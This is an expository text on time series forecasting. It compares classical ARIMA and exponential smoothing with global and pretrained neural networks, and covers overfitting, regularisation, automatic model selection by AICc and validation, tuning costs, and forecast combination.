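PatchTST, which uses patches in place of single time steps, was in part an answer to this result. Nie and colleagues reported that it generally beat the linear model, most clearly on the larger data sets. A 2023 Hugging Face article defended Autoformer, one of the original five. It compared Autoformer with the linear model on probabilistic forecasts of single series, and Autoformer had the lower MASE on all three data sets tested.

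PatchTST added patches and RevIN together, so its lead over the linear model does not by itself show that nonlinearity helped. In the preprocessing comparison above, Informer, another of the five transformers that lost to the linear model in 2022, had a MASE of 106.75 on raw M4 data, against 2.87 for linear regression. With differencing and scaling, Informer scored 2.25 and linear regression 2.27. Much of the transformer architecture's apparent failure came from not handling changing levels, and once that was fixed, the extra flexibility gained almost nothing on these short windows.

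### Better estimates or nonlinear patterns?

Global networks beat classical models on many data sets, but Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) argue in *The Simulacrum* that nonlinear patterns are not the main reason. They cite a 2021 study by Montero-Manso and Hyndman, which found that global networks often fit the training data worse than ARIMA or ETS but still forecast better. A model that captured additional nonlinear structure should fit the training data better. It seems more likely that classical models overfit short series, while networks avoid this by training on many series. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a network could capture some nonlinear structure and still fit the noise less closely.

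Montero-Manso and Scharth's own experiments separate the two explanations more cleanly. They trained a network entirely on series simulated from additive exponential smoothing models, which are linear. The network could not learn any nonlinear dynamics from such data, only a better way to forecast from a short history than maximum likelihood. On the real series of the first M competition, it had the lowest error among the 21 entrants by the contest's median error measure. They also cite SarSim0, a 2026 project that trained networks on simulated seasonal ARIMA series. Those networks beat automatic ARIMA on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark for pretrained models.

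Montero-Manso and Scharth attribute this to how the methods treat uncertainty. Automatic ARIMA selects one model, estimates one set of coefficients and forecasts as if both were correct. A network trained on thousands of simulated processes learns to average over all the processes that could plausibly have produced the observed series.

The network still has to be nonlinear to do this, even if every series is linear. Suppose three AR(1) series without noise have coefficients of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and each has just been 10 above its mean:

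| Coefficient | Previous distance from mean | Last distance | Next distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 6.4 |

A local model estimates a separate coefficient for each series, while a global model has to infer the coefficient from the window. Squaring the last distance and dividing by the previous one works for all three series, but no single weighted sum of the two distances does. Nonlinear units can therefore help a global network even when every series is linear, because the network uses them to identify which linear model applies.

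## Parameter count and overfitting

Neural networks with thousands of times as many parameters as classical models are often far less accurate when trained on one short series at a time, as would be expected if even classical models lose accuracy by overfitting such series. A network trained on many series at once has more data per parameter, so its size alone is a poor guide to how badly it will overfit.

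### Counting the parameters

Here is what several models have to estimate, leaving out the error variance:

| Model | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Simple exponential smoothing | 2 |
| Damped Holt–Winters for monthly data | 17 |
| Network with 12 inputs and 6 hidden units | 85 |
| TimesFM-3 | about 330 million |
| Largest Toto 2.0 | 2.45 billion |

Simple smoothing has one smoothing weight and a starting level. Damped Holt–Winters has three smoothing weights, a damping factor and 13 starting states: the level, the trend and 11 seasonal effects. The twelfth seasonal effect follows from the others because all twelve add up to zero. The small network has 12 × 6 = 72 input weights, 6 constants in the hidden units, 6 output weights and an output constant.

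Suppose the series has 60 monthly values. That gives Holt–Winters about 3.5 values per parameter. The network needs the first 12 values as input, which leaves 48 training examples for 85 weights. With more weights than examples, the network can nearly reproduce all 48 targets, including their noise.

### Bias and variance

Let $f$ be the best possible forecast given the past, and $\hat f$ the forecast of a fitted model. The expected squared error has three parts:

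$$E\big[(y-\hat f)^2\big]=\sigma^2+\big(E[\hat f]-f\big)^2+\text{Var}(\hat f)$$

No model can predict the noise, which has variance $\sigma^2$. The middle term is the squared bias, and the bias is the model's average forecast error if it were refit to many histories from the same process. The variance measures how much the forecast would change from one such history to the next. Extra parameters usually reduce bias and increase variance.

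Suppose a shop's monthly sales average 100, with a noise standard deviation of 5, but January's average differs from 100 by some amount $s$. Forecasting 100 for January gives a squared bias of $s^2$ and no variance. Using the average of five past Januaries instead gives no bias, but a variance of 25/5 = 5. Adding a January parameter therefore improves the forecast only if $s$ is larger than about 2.2. If $s$ is 1, the model without the parameter forecasts better, even though the January effect is real.

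Many parameters add up. For a linear regression with $p$ coefficients and $n$ observations, least squares gives these average squared errors, provided that the formula has the right form:

$$\text{on the data used for fitting: }\sigma^2\left(1-\frac{p}{n}\right),\qquad\text{on new data at the same inputs: }\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{p}{n}\right)$$

With 60 observations and 2 coefficients, the mean squared error is 0.97 times the noise variance on the past data and 1.03 times on new data. With 17 coefficients, the figures are 0.72 and 1.28, so the larger model's error is about a quarter lower on the past data but about a quarter higher on new data. Smoothing models are not linear in their weights, so these figures are only a rough guide to Holt–Winters.

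### Regularisation

A forecaster can use part of the estimated January effect instead of ignoring it or using it in full. If the true effect is 2.24, ignoring it adds 5 to the expected squared error through squared bias, and using the full estimate adds 5 through variance. Using half the estimate adds 2.5, made up of 1.25 in squared bias and 1.25 in variance.

Regularisation means holding a model's parameters back in this way. Weight decay, a common form, adds a penalty on large weights to the loss:

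$$L+\lambda\sum_i w_i^2$$

If $L$ is the sum of squared misses, the penalised estimate for the AR(1) model fitted earlier to the distances 10, 7 and 5 is $105/(149+\lambda)$. Setting $\lambda = 50$ lowers it from 0.70 to 0.53. Dropout switches off a random share of the hidden units at each training step, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Early stopping also limits how far the weights can move to fit noise, and averaging many networks reduces the variance that comes from random starting weights.

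Classical models also have constraints. Software normally keeps smoothing weights between 0 and 1, and damping pulls a trend towards zero. A regularised network with 85 weights can be less flexible in practice than its parameter count suggests.

### One count for all the series

The M4 competition included 48,000 monthly series. Fitting the damped Holt–Winters model to each requires estimating 17 numbers per series, or 816,000 in total. A global network shares its weights across all series, so a network with 5,000 weights stays that size regardless of how many series it is trained on.

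In *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020) fitted a single autoregression with 25 lags to all 617 monthly series of the first M competition together, using ordinary least squares. It forecast more accurately than automatic ARIMA, ETS or Theta, although automatic ARIMA used about 1,600 parameters for the same series.

Some recent models for long horizons are almost as small. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) describes SparseTSF, which can forecast 720 hours from the previous 720. A full linear model for this task has 519,120 parameters. SparseTSF forecasts each hour of the day from the same hour on earlier days and uses the same weights for all 24 hours. Forecasting 30 days from the previous 30 therefore needs 30 × 30 = 900 weights, and a smoothing step adds 25. All the series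 in a data set share these 925 weights. Models of this size remain competitive on the standard long-horizon benchmarks, most of which have strong daily cycles.

Published parameter counts can be unreliable. Ait Yahia and colleagues checked 16 code repositories and found discrepancies of up to 289-fold in reported parameter counts. One model had a published count of 840, but the count in its code was 1,680 because each weight is a complex number with two parts.

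A pretrained model used zero-shot fits none of its weights to the user's 60 values, so it cannot have overfitted them unless they were in its training data. Its weights may still suit the user's series badly. TimesFM-3 also had about 3,000 training points for each weight, although neighbouring points in a series carry much of the same information.

Montero-Manso and Scharth compared a pretrained network with maximum likelihood on series of 16 values simulated from simple exponential smoothing. The maximum likelihood fit used the correct model, so only the parameters had to be estimated, but it tended to underestimate the smoothing weight. The network, trained beforehand on other simulated series, estimated that weight more accurately over most of its range, though maximum likelihood did well when the weight was close to zero.

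### The theory of local and global models

Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove that one shared model can produce the same forecasts as 48,000 separate models, even if the series don't resemble each other. A local method is a fixed procedure that turns a history into a forecast, so two identical histories get identical forecasts. A single function can therefore map every history in the collection to the forecast its local model would have made. The proof shows only that such a function exists, and doesn't provide a way to learn a good one from data.

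Their second result concerns overfitting. Let $K$ be the number of series and $N$ the effective number of observations in each. Let $|\mathcal H_i|$ be the number of candidate functions among which a local method chooses for series $i$, and $|\mathcal J|$ the number among which a global method chooses for the whole set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected error on new data satisfies

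$$E_{\text{out}}^{\text{local}}<E_{\text{in}}^{\text{local}}+\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log|\mathcal H_i|+\log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}$$

$$E_{\text{out}}^{\text{global}}<E_{\text{in}}^{\text{global}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal J|+\log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}$$

where $E_{\text{in}}$ is the average error on the data used for fitting. Every new series adds a term to the sum in the local bound, which cancels the benefit of the extra data. In the global bound, the numerator stays the same while the denominator grows.

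A computer stores a parameter in 64 bits, so a model with $p$ parameters has at most $2^{64p}$ versions, a number whose natural logarithm is about $44p$. If we assume 60 independent observations for each of the M4's monthly series and ignore the small term in $\delta$, the square root is about 2.5 for local Holt–Winters and 0.2 for a global network with 5,000 weights. A global model could have 816,000 weights before its guarantee became as weak as that of the local models.

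The bounds hold under several conditions:

- Errors lie between 0 and 1, if necessary after rescaling. A gap of 2.5 therefore guarantees nothing at all.
- The series are independent of one another. If the same weather drives the sales of all 10,000 products, they provide much less evidence than 10,000 unrelated series.
- The researcher fixes the candidate functions before seeing the data.
- The months within a series are autocorrelated, so the effective number of observations is usually below 60.

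The bounds also describe only the average over the whole set. For a single series, a local model that chooses from the same functions has the better guarantee, because it only has to fit that series. Montero-Manso and Hyndman describe choosing the method with the better bound as a heuristic. A small gap between past and future errors doesn't help much if the model fits the past badly.

### When one model for all series fails

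The equivalence proof assumes that the global function uses the whole history, and the equivalence can fail when it doesn't. For example, half of a large set of series might follow an AR(1) process with a coefficient of 0.8, and the other half an AR(1) process with a coefficient of −0.8. All have a mean of 100 and normally distributed errors with variance $\sigma^2$. After a value of 110, the expected next value is 108 in the first group and 92 in the second. A global model that uses only the last value cannot distinguish the groups, so its best forecast is always 100.

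| Model | Mean squared error one step ahead |
|---|---|
| Local AR(1), coefficient known | $\sigma^2$ |
| Any global model that uses one past value | $2.78\,\sigma^2$ |
| Best global linear model, any number of past values | $1.64\,\sigma^2$ |

The linear model improves with a longer memory because the value two steps back has the same coefficient, 0.64, in both groups. A nonlinear network can nearly match the local result because it can infer the coefficient from a long enough window.

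Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, tested pretrained models on a harder version of this problem. They simulated pairs of processes with opposite rules and made the last 96 values identical, so only the earlier history could reveal which rule applied. On the AR(1) pair, TimesFM 2.5's scaled error, measured against the best possible forecast, was 0.263 with 96 values and 0.177 with 512. A calculation given everything except the sign of the rule had an error below 0.001 with 512 values, though it was tested at only one strength of the rule. The history contained enough information to identify the rule, but TimesFM used only part of it.

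Real data can cause a similar failure. Montero-Manso and Hyndman pooled all 100,000 M4 series, from hourly to yearly, and gave each global model only the last 12 values. For one-step-ahead forecasts, the linear model had a MASE of 0.928 and the network 0.815, compared with 0.762 for ARIMA. When the network also received the frequency and other features of each series, its MASE fell to 0.760.

A model fitted to many series can be too inflexible even when they all have the same frequency. Montero-Manso and Hyndman randomly split the M4's monthly series into ten groups and fitted a separate linear model to each group. This improved the forecasts, although each model had a tenth of the data and the series within a group were no more alike than those in the full set.

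### Two tests on the same 1,045 series

In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) compared eight statistical methods with ten machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly series from the M3 competition. Each series had 81 to 126 months of history, and the test covered the following 18 months. They trained every network on one series at a time. The basic network, an MLP, had up to five inputs and eleven hidden units, or up to 78 weights.

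The table gives the squared error on the history, as a percentage of the squared mean of the series, and the sMAPE of forecasts one month ahead:

| Method | Error on the past | Forecast sMAPE |
|---|---|---|
| ETS | 2.30 | 7.12 |
| ARIMA | 2.59 | 7.19 |
| Bayesian neural network | 2.11 | 8.17 |
| MLP | 2.11 | 8.39 |
| Naive2 | 3.66 | 8.58 |
| LSTM | 1.84 | 11.67 |

All three networks fit the past data more closely than ETS and ARIMA but forecast less accurately. The LSTM had the closest fit in this table and the worst forecasts. Over all 18 months, the MLP had a forecast error of 12.29, compared with 11.26 for ETS and 11.28 for ARIMA.

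Makridakis and colleagues suggest overfitting as a likely cause of the MLP's weaker forecasts. Their ARIMA software penalised extra parameters, but the MLP had no early-stopping rule, only a limit of 500 iterations. The study is therefore better evidence against lightly regularised networks on short single series than against networks in general. Data preparation also mattered, since the MLP's one-month score improved to 7.96 without detrending, though it was still worse than ARIMA's.

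For the follow-up in 2022, Makridakis and colleagues trained global networks on the same series. They used DeepAR, a feed-forward network, a transformer and WaveNet, a convolutional network originally designed to generate audio. Each network score below comes from the median forecast of 50 networks of that type, and the last row from the median of all 200:

| sMAPE | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | All |
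|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 9.55 | 11.03 | 15.36 | 11.98 |
| ETS | 9.09 | 10.68 | 13.72 | 11.17 |
| Median of ETS and ARIMA | 8.93 | 10.31 | 13.66 | 10.97 |
| DeepAR | 9.23 | 10.91 | 13.60 | 11.25 |
| Transformer | 9.21 | 11.09 | 13.80 | 11.36 |
| Feed-forward | 10.09 | 10.75 | 13.69 | 11.51 |
| WaveNet | 10.41 | 10.66 | 13.45 | 11.51 |
| 200 networks | 8.83 | 9.90 | 12.50 | 10.41 |

The ARIMA and ETS scores differ from those in the 2018 study, probably because that study transformed the data first. No single type of network beat ETS. All 200 networks combined beat the median of ETS and ARIMA by 5% on sMAPE and 2% on MASE. They took about 14 days of computing, excluding tuning, compared with 78 minutes for the two classical models. About 75 networks would have given nearly the same accuracy.

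The improvement since 2018 cannot all come from global training. The newer networks also had different designs and more careful tuning, and the best result needed a combination of four types.

### Short and long horizons

One month ahead, the 200 networks had an sMAPE of 8.55, worse than the 7.91 of the ETS–ARIMA median. The networks became more accurate than the median at the fourth month, and by the eighteenth their sMAPE was 13.81, compared with 15.07. Makridakis and colleagues attribute this reversal to how the models are trained. ETS and ARIMA minimise errors one step ahead, whereas the deep networks are trained to forecast the whole horizon, which makes them somewhat less accurate in the first months.

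To test this, they fitted Holt's method to the 1,045 series twice, once minimising the error one step ahead and once minimising the average error over 18 steps. The one-step version forecast better at short horizons and worse at long ones. Both versions have the same formula and number of parameters, so the training target alone can produce such a reversal.

Training networks to forecast several steps directly may not fully explain why they overtook ARIMA at longer horizons. DeepAR also overtook it, despite training on the next value and forecasting recursively, much as ARIMA does. Global training may have helped by making DeepAR's parameter estimates less noisy, since recursive forecasting compounds small errors in them.

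### A global model that was too simple

The follow-up also covered all 3,003 M3 series. The 200 networks scored 12.27 and the ETS–ARIMA median 13.04. A global linear autoregression came last with 16.99, behind Naive2 at 15.46. It did slightly better than ETS on yearly data (16.72 against 17.00) but much worse on quarterly data (17.52 against 9.68).

Overfitting cannot be the reason, since this model had only as many lags as steps to forecast (18 for monthly series and 8 for quarterly ones). Makridakis and colleagues point out that a single linear formula does not easily fit the different seasonal patterns of many series, while a local model can adapt to each.

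Its short memory probably also reduced its accuracy. In the first M competition's monthly data, Montero-Manso and Hyndman found that the error of a global linear model fell by almost 30% between 12 and 13 lags, and fell again after 24. On the M3's monthly series, their linear model was less accurate than the local methods when the shortest series limited its number of lags. It was more accurate when they dropped shorter series to allow more lags, although this also changed the test set. Without this change, a global network was nearly as accurate as the local methods.

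### Does a larger pretrained model forecast better?

Model size has had a modest and uneven effect on accuracy. *Moirai 2.0* (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a pretrained Salesforce model that is more accurate than the best earlier version and thirty times smaller. Its architecture and training data were also new, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Within the new family, accuracy levelled off as the number of parameters grew. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) found that larger versions of Chronos-Bolt and an earlier Moirai were generally more accurate than smaller ones, but that newer models often beat larger, older ones.

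In *Toto 2.0*, Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) report steadier gains from increasing model size. They trained five models with 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters, and each was more accurate than the next smaller one. They tuned the training settings on a small model and transferred them to all five sizes, which may explain why these models scaled more reliably than earlier families. The three largest models also trained on about 50% more data than the two smallest, so not every improvement is due to size alone.

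Dai and colleagues estimated how large such gains are from 21 pretrained models on 23 forecasting tasks. With $R$ for the MASE relative to seasonal naive, $N$ for millions of parameters, $L$ for the length of the history and $H$ for the horizon, their fitted formula is

$$\log R=0.966+0.043\log H-0.362\log L-0.00185\log N\log L+0.0222(\log L)^2$$

The formula includes the product of $\log N$ and $\log L$, so size helps more when the history is longer. With 2,048 past values, ten times as many parameters lower the predicted error by about 3%, and going from 4 million parameters to 2.5 billion lowers it by about 9%. When the researchers refitted the formula without the Toto 2.0 models, it predicted those models' average errors at this history length to within about 1%. But every task had more than 1,000 past values, so the formula is no guide to a series of 60 monthly values.

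*EnergyBench* (2026) compared 15 pretrained models on live day-ahead forecasts for European power markets in October and November 2026. Larger models did somewhat better overall, mainly because the smallest were weak. Among the 11 models with more than about 100 million parameters, size had no clear relation to error. TimesFM-3, the largest of the 15, ranked near the middle when the models used only past values. Access to weather forecasts made a bigger difference than size, since every model that used them beat every model that did not.

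## Choosing a model automatically

Fitting a classical model requires choices such as how many past values and errors an ARIMA model uses, or whether an exponential smoothing model has a trend. Software can now make these choices in about a second per series. Neural networks involve many more choices and take far longer to tune. With both kinds of model, averaging several candidates often gives better forecasts than picking one.

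### The manual cycle

Box and Jenkins's 1970 book is the classic text that popularised ARIMA, according to OTexts' *8.12 Further reading*. It taught analysts to work in a cycle of identification, estimation and checking.

To identify a model, the analyst differences the series until it looks stationary and then plots its autocorrelations and partial autocorrelations. A partial autocorrelation is the correlation between two values after removing the effect of the values between them. For an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.7, the autocorrelations fade gradually (0.7, 0.49, 0.34), while the partial autocorrelations are 0.7 at lag 1 and zero after that. For a model with one moving-average coefficient of 0.8, the autocorrelations are 0.49 at lag 1 and zero after that, while the partial autocorrelations fade. If both fade, the model needs both autoregressive and moving-average terms, but the plots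 no longer show how many. The plots are also noisy, and with 60 values even white noise often produces autocorrelations as large as 0.2.

The analyst then estimates the coefficients and checks the forecast errors. If errors twelve months apart are still correlated, the model probably needs a seasonal term, and the analyst repeats the process. For the airline-passenger series, Box and Jenkins arrived at an ARIMA(0,1,1)(0,1,1)₁₂ model of the logarithms, which has only two coefficients.

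Hyndman and Khandakar (2008) point out in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* that a business may have to forecast more than a thousand product lines every month, with nobody trained to do it. Large retailers need close to a million forecasts a day. These demands make it hard to follow Jenkins's view that "model building is best done by the human brain", which Makridakis and colleagues quote in their 2022 study.

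### Searching for an ARIMA model

Hyndman and Khandakar's algorithm is the usual way to automate ARIMA, though it was not the first. It begins by choosing the number of differences with statistical tests. KPSS tests set the number of ordinary differences, and in the 2008 version, a test of whether the seasonal pattern changes over time sets the number of seasonal differences. The algorithm then searches for the other orders by comparing AICc, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

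AICc cannot also choose how many times to difference the series, because differencing changes the data. A model of 60 monthly values and a model of the 59 changes between them are fitted to different data, so their AICc values are not comparable. Adjusting the likelihood allows the comparison, but Hyndman and Khandakar found that this tends to result in too many differences.

With the default limits, a seasonal series still has 324 possible combinations of orders, so the algorithm fits only some of them:

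1. It fits four starting models. For data without a season these are ARIMA(2,*d*,2), ARIMA(0,*d*,0), ARIMA(1,*d*,0) and ARIMA(0,*d*,1). Seasonal data get the same four with matching seasonal terms.
2. It takes the model with the lowest AICc and tries its neighbours, which have one order higher or lower by one, or two orders changed together, or the constant added or removed.
3. Whenever a neighbour has a lower AICc, the search moves there and continues. It stops when no neighbour is better.

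Suppose ARIMA(0,1,1) is the best of the four starting models. Its neighbours include ARIMA(1,1,1), ARIMA(0,1,2) and ARIMA(1,1,2). If ARIMA(1,1,1) has the lowest AICc, the next round can reach ARIMA(2,1,1). The search is fast, but it can miss a better model several steps away. It always returns a model, because ARIMA(0,*d*,0) has no coefficients that could fail to fit. The Python version from Nixtla, a forecasting software company, limits the search to 94 models by default.

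The procedure doesn't automate every decision. Hyndman and Khandakar chose to take logarithms of the number of overseas visitors to Australia, a series whose seasonal swings grow with its level, before applying the procedure.

### How AICc works

For a model with $k$ estimated parameters, including the error variance, and maximised likelihood $L$, fitted to $T$ values, the criterion is

$$\text{AICc}=-2\log L+2k+\frac{2k(k+1)}{T-k-1}$$

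The first two terms are Akaike's information criterion (AIC), from 1974, and the third is a correction for short series. An earlier version of the OTexts textbook left out the 2 in the correction's numerator, as OTexts' *Changelog* records, and copies with the wrong formula are still online.

The penalty of $2k$ is related to the errors on past and new data in the previous section. With $p$ coefficients and $n$ observations, those errors were proportional to $1-p/n$ and $1+p/n$. For normally distributed errors, $-2\log L$ is a constant plus $T$ times the logarithm of the mean squared error, so on this scale the expected gap between past and new data is

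$$n\log\frac{1+p/n}{1-p/n}\approx 2p$$

For 17 coefficients and 60 observations, the left side is about 35 and the right side is 34. AIC therefore corrects for roughly the amount by which the in-sample fit overstates the model's accuracy.

Here is a choice between an AR(1) and an ARMA(2,2), each with a mean, for an invented series of 24 values. The constant is the same for both models, so the table leaves it out:

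| | AR(1) | ARMA(2,2) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, $k$ | 3 | 6 |
| Mean squared error on the history | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| $24\times\log(\text{mean squared error})$ | 33.3 | 26.4 |
| AIC | 39.3 | 38.4 |
| AICc | 40.5 | 43.3 |

The ARMA(2,2) fits the history better than the AR(1) and has a lower AIC, but the short-sample correction adds 4.9 to its score and only 1.2 to the AR(1)'s, so AICc selects the AR(1). If the series had 200 values and the mean squared errors were the same, AICc would favor the ARMA(2,2) by about 51 points.

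### Searching for an ETS model

ETS has only 18 combinations of error, trend and season, so the software can fit every admissible form and pick the one with the lowest AICc. It normally skips the three forms with additive errors and a multiplicative season, because they can require division by a number close to zero. Zeros or negative values in the series rule out all multiplicative components, which leaves six forms.

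Likelihood is useful for choosing a model automatically because some models differ only in their error terms and can give identical point forecasts, in which case measures of point accuracy can't distinguish between them.

The penalty can be severe for short seasonal series. With 24 monthly values, simple smoothing has three parameters and a total penalty of 7.2. Adding an additive seasonal component raises these to 15 and 90. To be selected, the seasonal model would need a mean squared error about one-thirtieth that of simple smoothing. In Ebrahim and El-Kotory's simulations, automatic ETS did not choose a seasonal model for any of the 200 series of this length generated by a seasonal ETS process.

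Forecasters also cannot use AICc to choose between ETS and ARIMA. For 55 years of US electricity generation, Hyndman and Khandakar's software gave an AICc of 635 for the best ETS model and 580 for the best ARIMA model. These scores are not comparable, because the ETS score leaves out constant terms and the ARIMA likelihood covers the 54 yearly changes instead of the 55 levels. The choice still matters, because the two models gave different forecasts. Ten years ahead, the ETS model forecast 4,371 billion kilowatt-hours and the ARIMA model 4,529, and the ETS model's 95% interval was almost four times as wide.

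### Validation instead of a formula

A forecaster can compare any two methods by holding back the most recent data, forecasting it with both and keeping the more accurate method. Nixtla's *Automatic Model Selection with StatsForecast for Time Series Forecasting* describes software that makes this comparison for each series, choosing among automatic ARIMA, ETS, Theta and another smoothing method.

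*Another look at forecast selection and combination* (Kourentzes, Barrow and Petropoulos, 2018) compares choosing a model by validation with choosing one by information criteria. Validation works for methods that have no likelihood, and it can use the error measure and horizon that the user cares about. Information criteria are based on one-step errors, which are a good guide to longer horizons only if the model is correct. But validation requires holding back data, and if the bicycle shop holds back three months, it has only three values for judging every candidate. Hyndman and Khandakar therefore prefer a penalised fit for single series.

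Neural forecasters nearly always rely on validation. AIC assumes that the parameters maximise the likelihood, but early stopping ends training before they do. AICc can also fail. For the earlier network, with 85 weights and 48 training examples, the correction term would have a negative denominator, which turns the total penalty into a bonus of more than 200 points.

### What tuning a network costs

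A network's hyperparameters are the settings that gradient descent doesn't determine, including the length of the input window. For DeepAR, Makridakis and colleagues considered one to nine layers, 2 to 512 cells per layer, two types of cell and several dropout rates. They also searched over eight training settings, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data, as well as whether to transform the data and whether to give the network each series' field as an input.

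Trying every combination of settings was impossible, so the researchers used a search method called the Tree-of-Parzen-Estimators. It tracks which settings have done well and which badly, and favours new ones that are more like the good settings than the bad ones. Each trial meant training a network and scoring it on the last stretch of the training history, equal in length to the forecast horizon.

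| Network | Hours of tuning |
|---|---|
| DeepAR | 3,193 |
| WaveNet | 3,077 |
| Feed-forward | 512 |
| Transformer | 507 |

That is about 300 days of computing in total. Tuning DeepAR took 21 times as long as training the final 50 networks and forecasting with them. ETS and ARIMA together took 78 minutes, including choosing the models. Makridakis and colleagues left tuning out of their main comparison of computing time because it depends on how many settings the researchers try and how experienced they are. Another team might have used far less computing time, but it would still have had to decide which settings to try and when to stop.

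The choice was easier than it is for a single series because the networks were global. Each trial had 18 validation months from each of 1,045 series, or 18,810 values, so a lucky month in one series had little influence on the result.

### Why forecasters average over seeds

The seed is the number that determines a network's random starting weights. A seed may do well on one validation window by luck, which is a risk if a researcher treats the seed as another setting and keeps the one with the best validation score.

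Averaging avoids the choice. Suppose each network's forecast has variance $v$ around the forecast that an average over all seeds would give. If the seeds are independent, the average of $n$ networks has variance $v/n$, so ten networks remove 90% of this variation. The networks also share errors that no number of seeds removes, such as those from an unsuitable design or from noise in the training data. If $v$ now stands for the variance of a network's total forecast error, and $\rho$ for the correlation between the errors of any two networks, the average has an error variance of

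$$v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If the networks' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten networks reduces the error variance to 64% of a single network's. Averaging 50 reduces it to 60.8%, and adding more cannot bring it below 60%. This is why accuracy stopped improving much after about 75 networks in the M3 follow-up. Mixing four types of network can help more than training extra networks of one type with different seeds, because networks with different designs tend to make less similar errors.

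The method used to combine the networks' forecasts also matters. Kourentzes and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the mean became reliable only with many networks, while the median stabilized with fewer.

### Why selection adds error

A model's AICc score depends on a finite, noisy history, so a few different observations could change the fitted parameters, the ranking and the chosen model. In a reader's question published in Hyndsight's *Unit root tests and ARIMA models* (2014), the default unit root test led to an ARIMA(1,0,0) and another standard test led to an ARIMA(1,2,1) for the same series. The first model's forecasts settle at a fixed level, while the second model's forecasts, if it has no constant, approach a straight line that can rise or fall indefinitely.

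More candidates also mean more chances to pick a wrong one. ETS forecast the M3's seasonal series better than automatic ARIMA, and Hyndman suggested this was because ARIMA has many more seasonal models to choose from. ARIMA did better on the yearly series, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. Ebrahim and El-Kotory measured the effect more directly on short artificial series, where having to choose the orders raised automatic ARIMA's error by 10 to 14%.

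A forecaster can use the scores as weights instead of picking a winner. If $\Delta_i$ is the gap between a model's AICc and the lowest one, the Akaike weight is

$$w_i=\frac{e^{-\Delta_i/2}}{\sum_j e^{-\Delta_j/2}}$$

In the example above, the gap of 2.8 gives the AR(1) a weight of about 0.8 and the ARMA(2,2) about 0.2. If they forecast 100 and 110, the weighted forecast is 102. If one new observation reversed the ranking, the forecast from the selected model would jump from 100 to 110, while the weighted forecast would move gradually.

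Plain averages often do as well as weighted ones, because the weights are estimates and have errors too. The formula for averaging networks also applies here. If two models have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.6, their average has 20% less error variance than either one. Selection can beat that only if it often picks the better model for each series.

However, if one model's error variance is twice the other's, with the same correlation, their average is 17% worse than the better model alone. Kourentzes and colleagues also note that no weights can make a set of purely seasonal forecasts suitable for a series without a season. They recommend narrowing the candidates to a reasonable pool before combining them. Selection is the extreme case, where the pool has one member. In various tests, their automatic rule for choosing the pool beat both selecting one model and combining them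 all.

### A median of four

Petropoulos and Svetunkov's *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models* (2020) describes their M4 competition entry, which took the median of four automatic forecasts: ETS, ARIMA, a Theta method that estimates its own $\theta$, and complex exponential smoothing, which can move between a level and a trend without a choice between separate forms. The entry came sixth for point forecasts, only slightly behind the second-placed entry.

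The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two. If the forecasts are 90, 104, 106 and 107, the median is 105 and the mean is 101.75, so one stray forecast has less effect on the median. Here is how much higher each alternative's error was than the median's, over all 100,000 series:

| | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| ETS | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| ARIMA | 6.7% | 6.5% |
| Complex exponential smoothing | 8.5% | 9.6% |
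| Theta variant | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Mean of the four | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Most of the gain came from combining forecasts, and using the median instead of the mean made little difference overall. It did matter for hourly data, where the mean of the four forecasts was 16% worse than the median. Complex exponential smoothing performed badly on those series, with an sMAPE more than twice that of the median.

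More elaborate weighting helped little in the same contest. In *GROEC*, Fiorucci and Louzada (2020) combined Theta, ETS and ARIMA using weights from cross-validation and came fifth. The second-place method learned its weights from many series.

The combination also takes little computing time. In Petropoulos and Svetunkov's test, it took 4.3 seconds per series for 20 years of monthly data, compared with 1.9 for automatic ARIMA and 0.8 for ETS.

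Combining forecasts is not always more accurate than selecting one model. In Ebrahim and El-Kotory's simulations, automatic ARIMA was more accurate on average than the mean of the ARIMA, ETS and Theta forecasts, and the median was slightly less accurate than the mean. Several of the simulated processes were ARIMA models, which favours choosing an ARIMA model, and Theta failed on one type of seasonal series. The M4 competition is better evidence for business data, where nobody knows the true process.

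### Letting the developer choose

With a pretrained model such as TimesFM-3, the developers have already chosen the number of layers, the patch length and the training data, and they did the search once for all users. The user still chooses how much history to supply, whether to add other series, and a few output options.

Those remaining choices can make forecasts worse. Ebrahim and El-Kotory gave TimesFM-3 the month of the year as an extra input on seasonal series, and its error rose in seven of the eight settings they tried, in one case from a MASE of 1.12 to 1.19. The study's conclusions did not change when they switched to the options that the model's developers use in benchmark tests, which include ruling out negative forecasts for series that are never negative.

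Users of pretrained models still have to choose among them. They can again compare candidates on held-out recent data, which takes little work because the models need no training. Public rankings are a weaker guide if developers used the same benchmarks to choose between designs, because the best score among many attempts is partly due to chance.

### Automated tools for neural forecasting

When Makridakis and colleagues chose their software, general tools for automatic machine learning such as AutoKeras were easy to use but hard to adapt to forecasting. By 2025, there were automatic tools built for forecasting. NeuralForecast, an open-source package from Nixtla, offers automatic versions of networks such as N-BEATS. They search over settings including the window length, learning rate and random seed, and keep the combination with the lowest validation error. By default they try ten combinations,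 so the search takes far less computation than the one for the M3 but is much less thorough.

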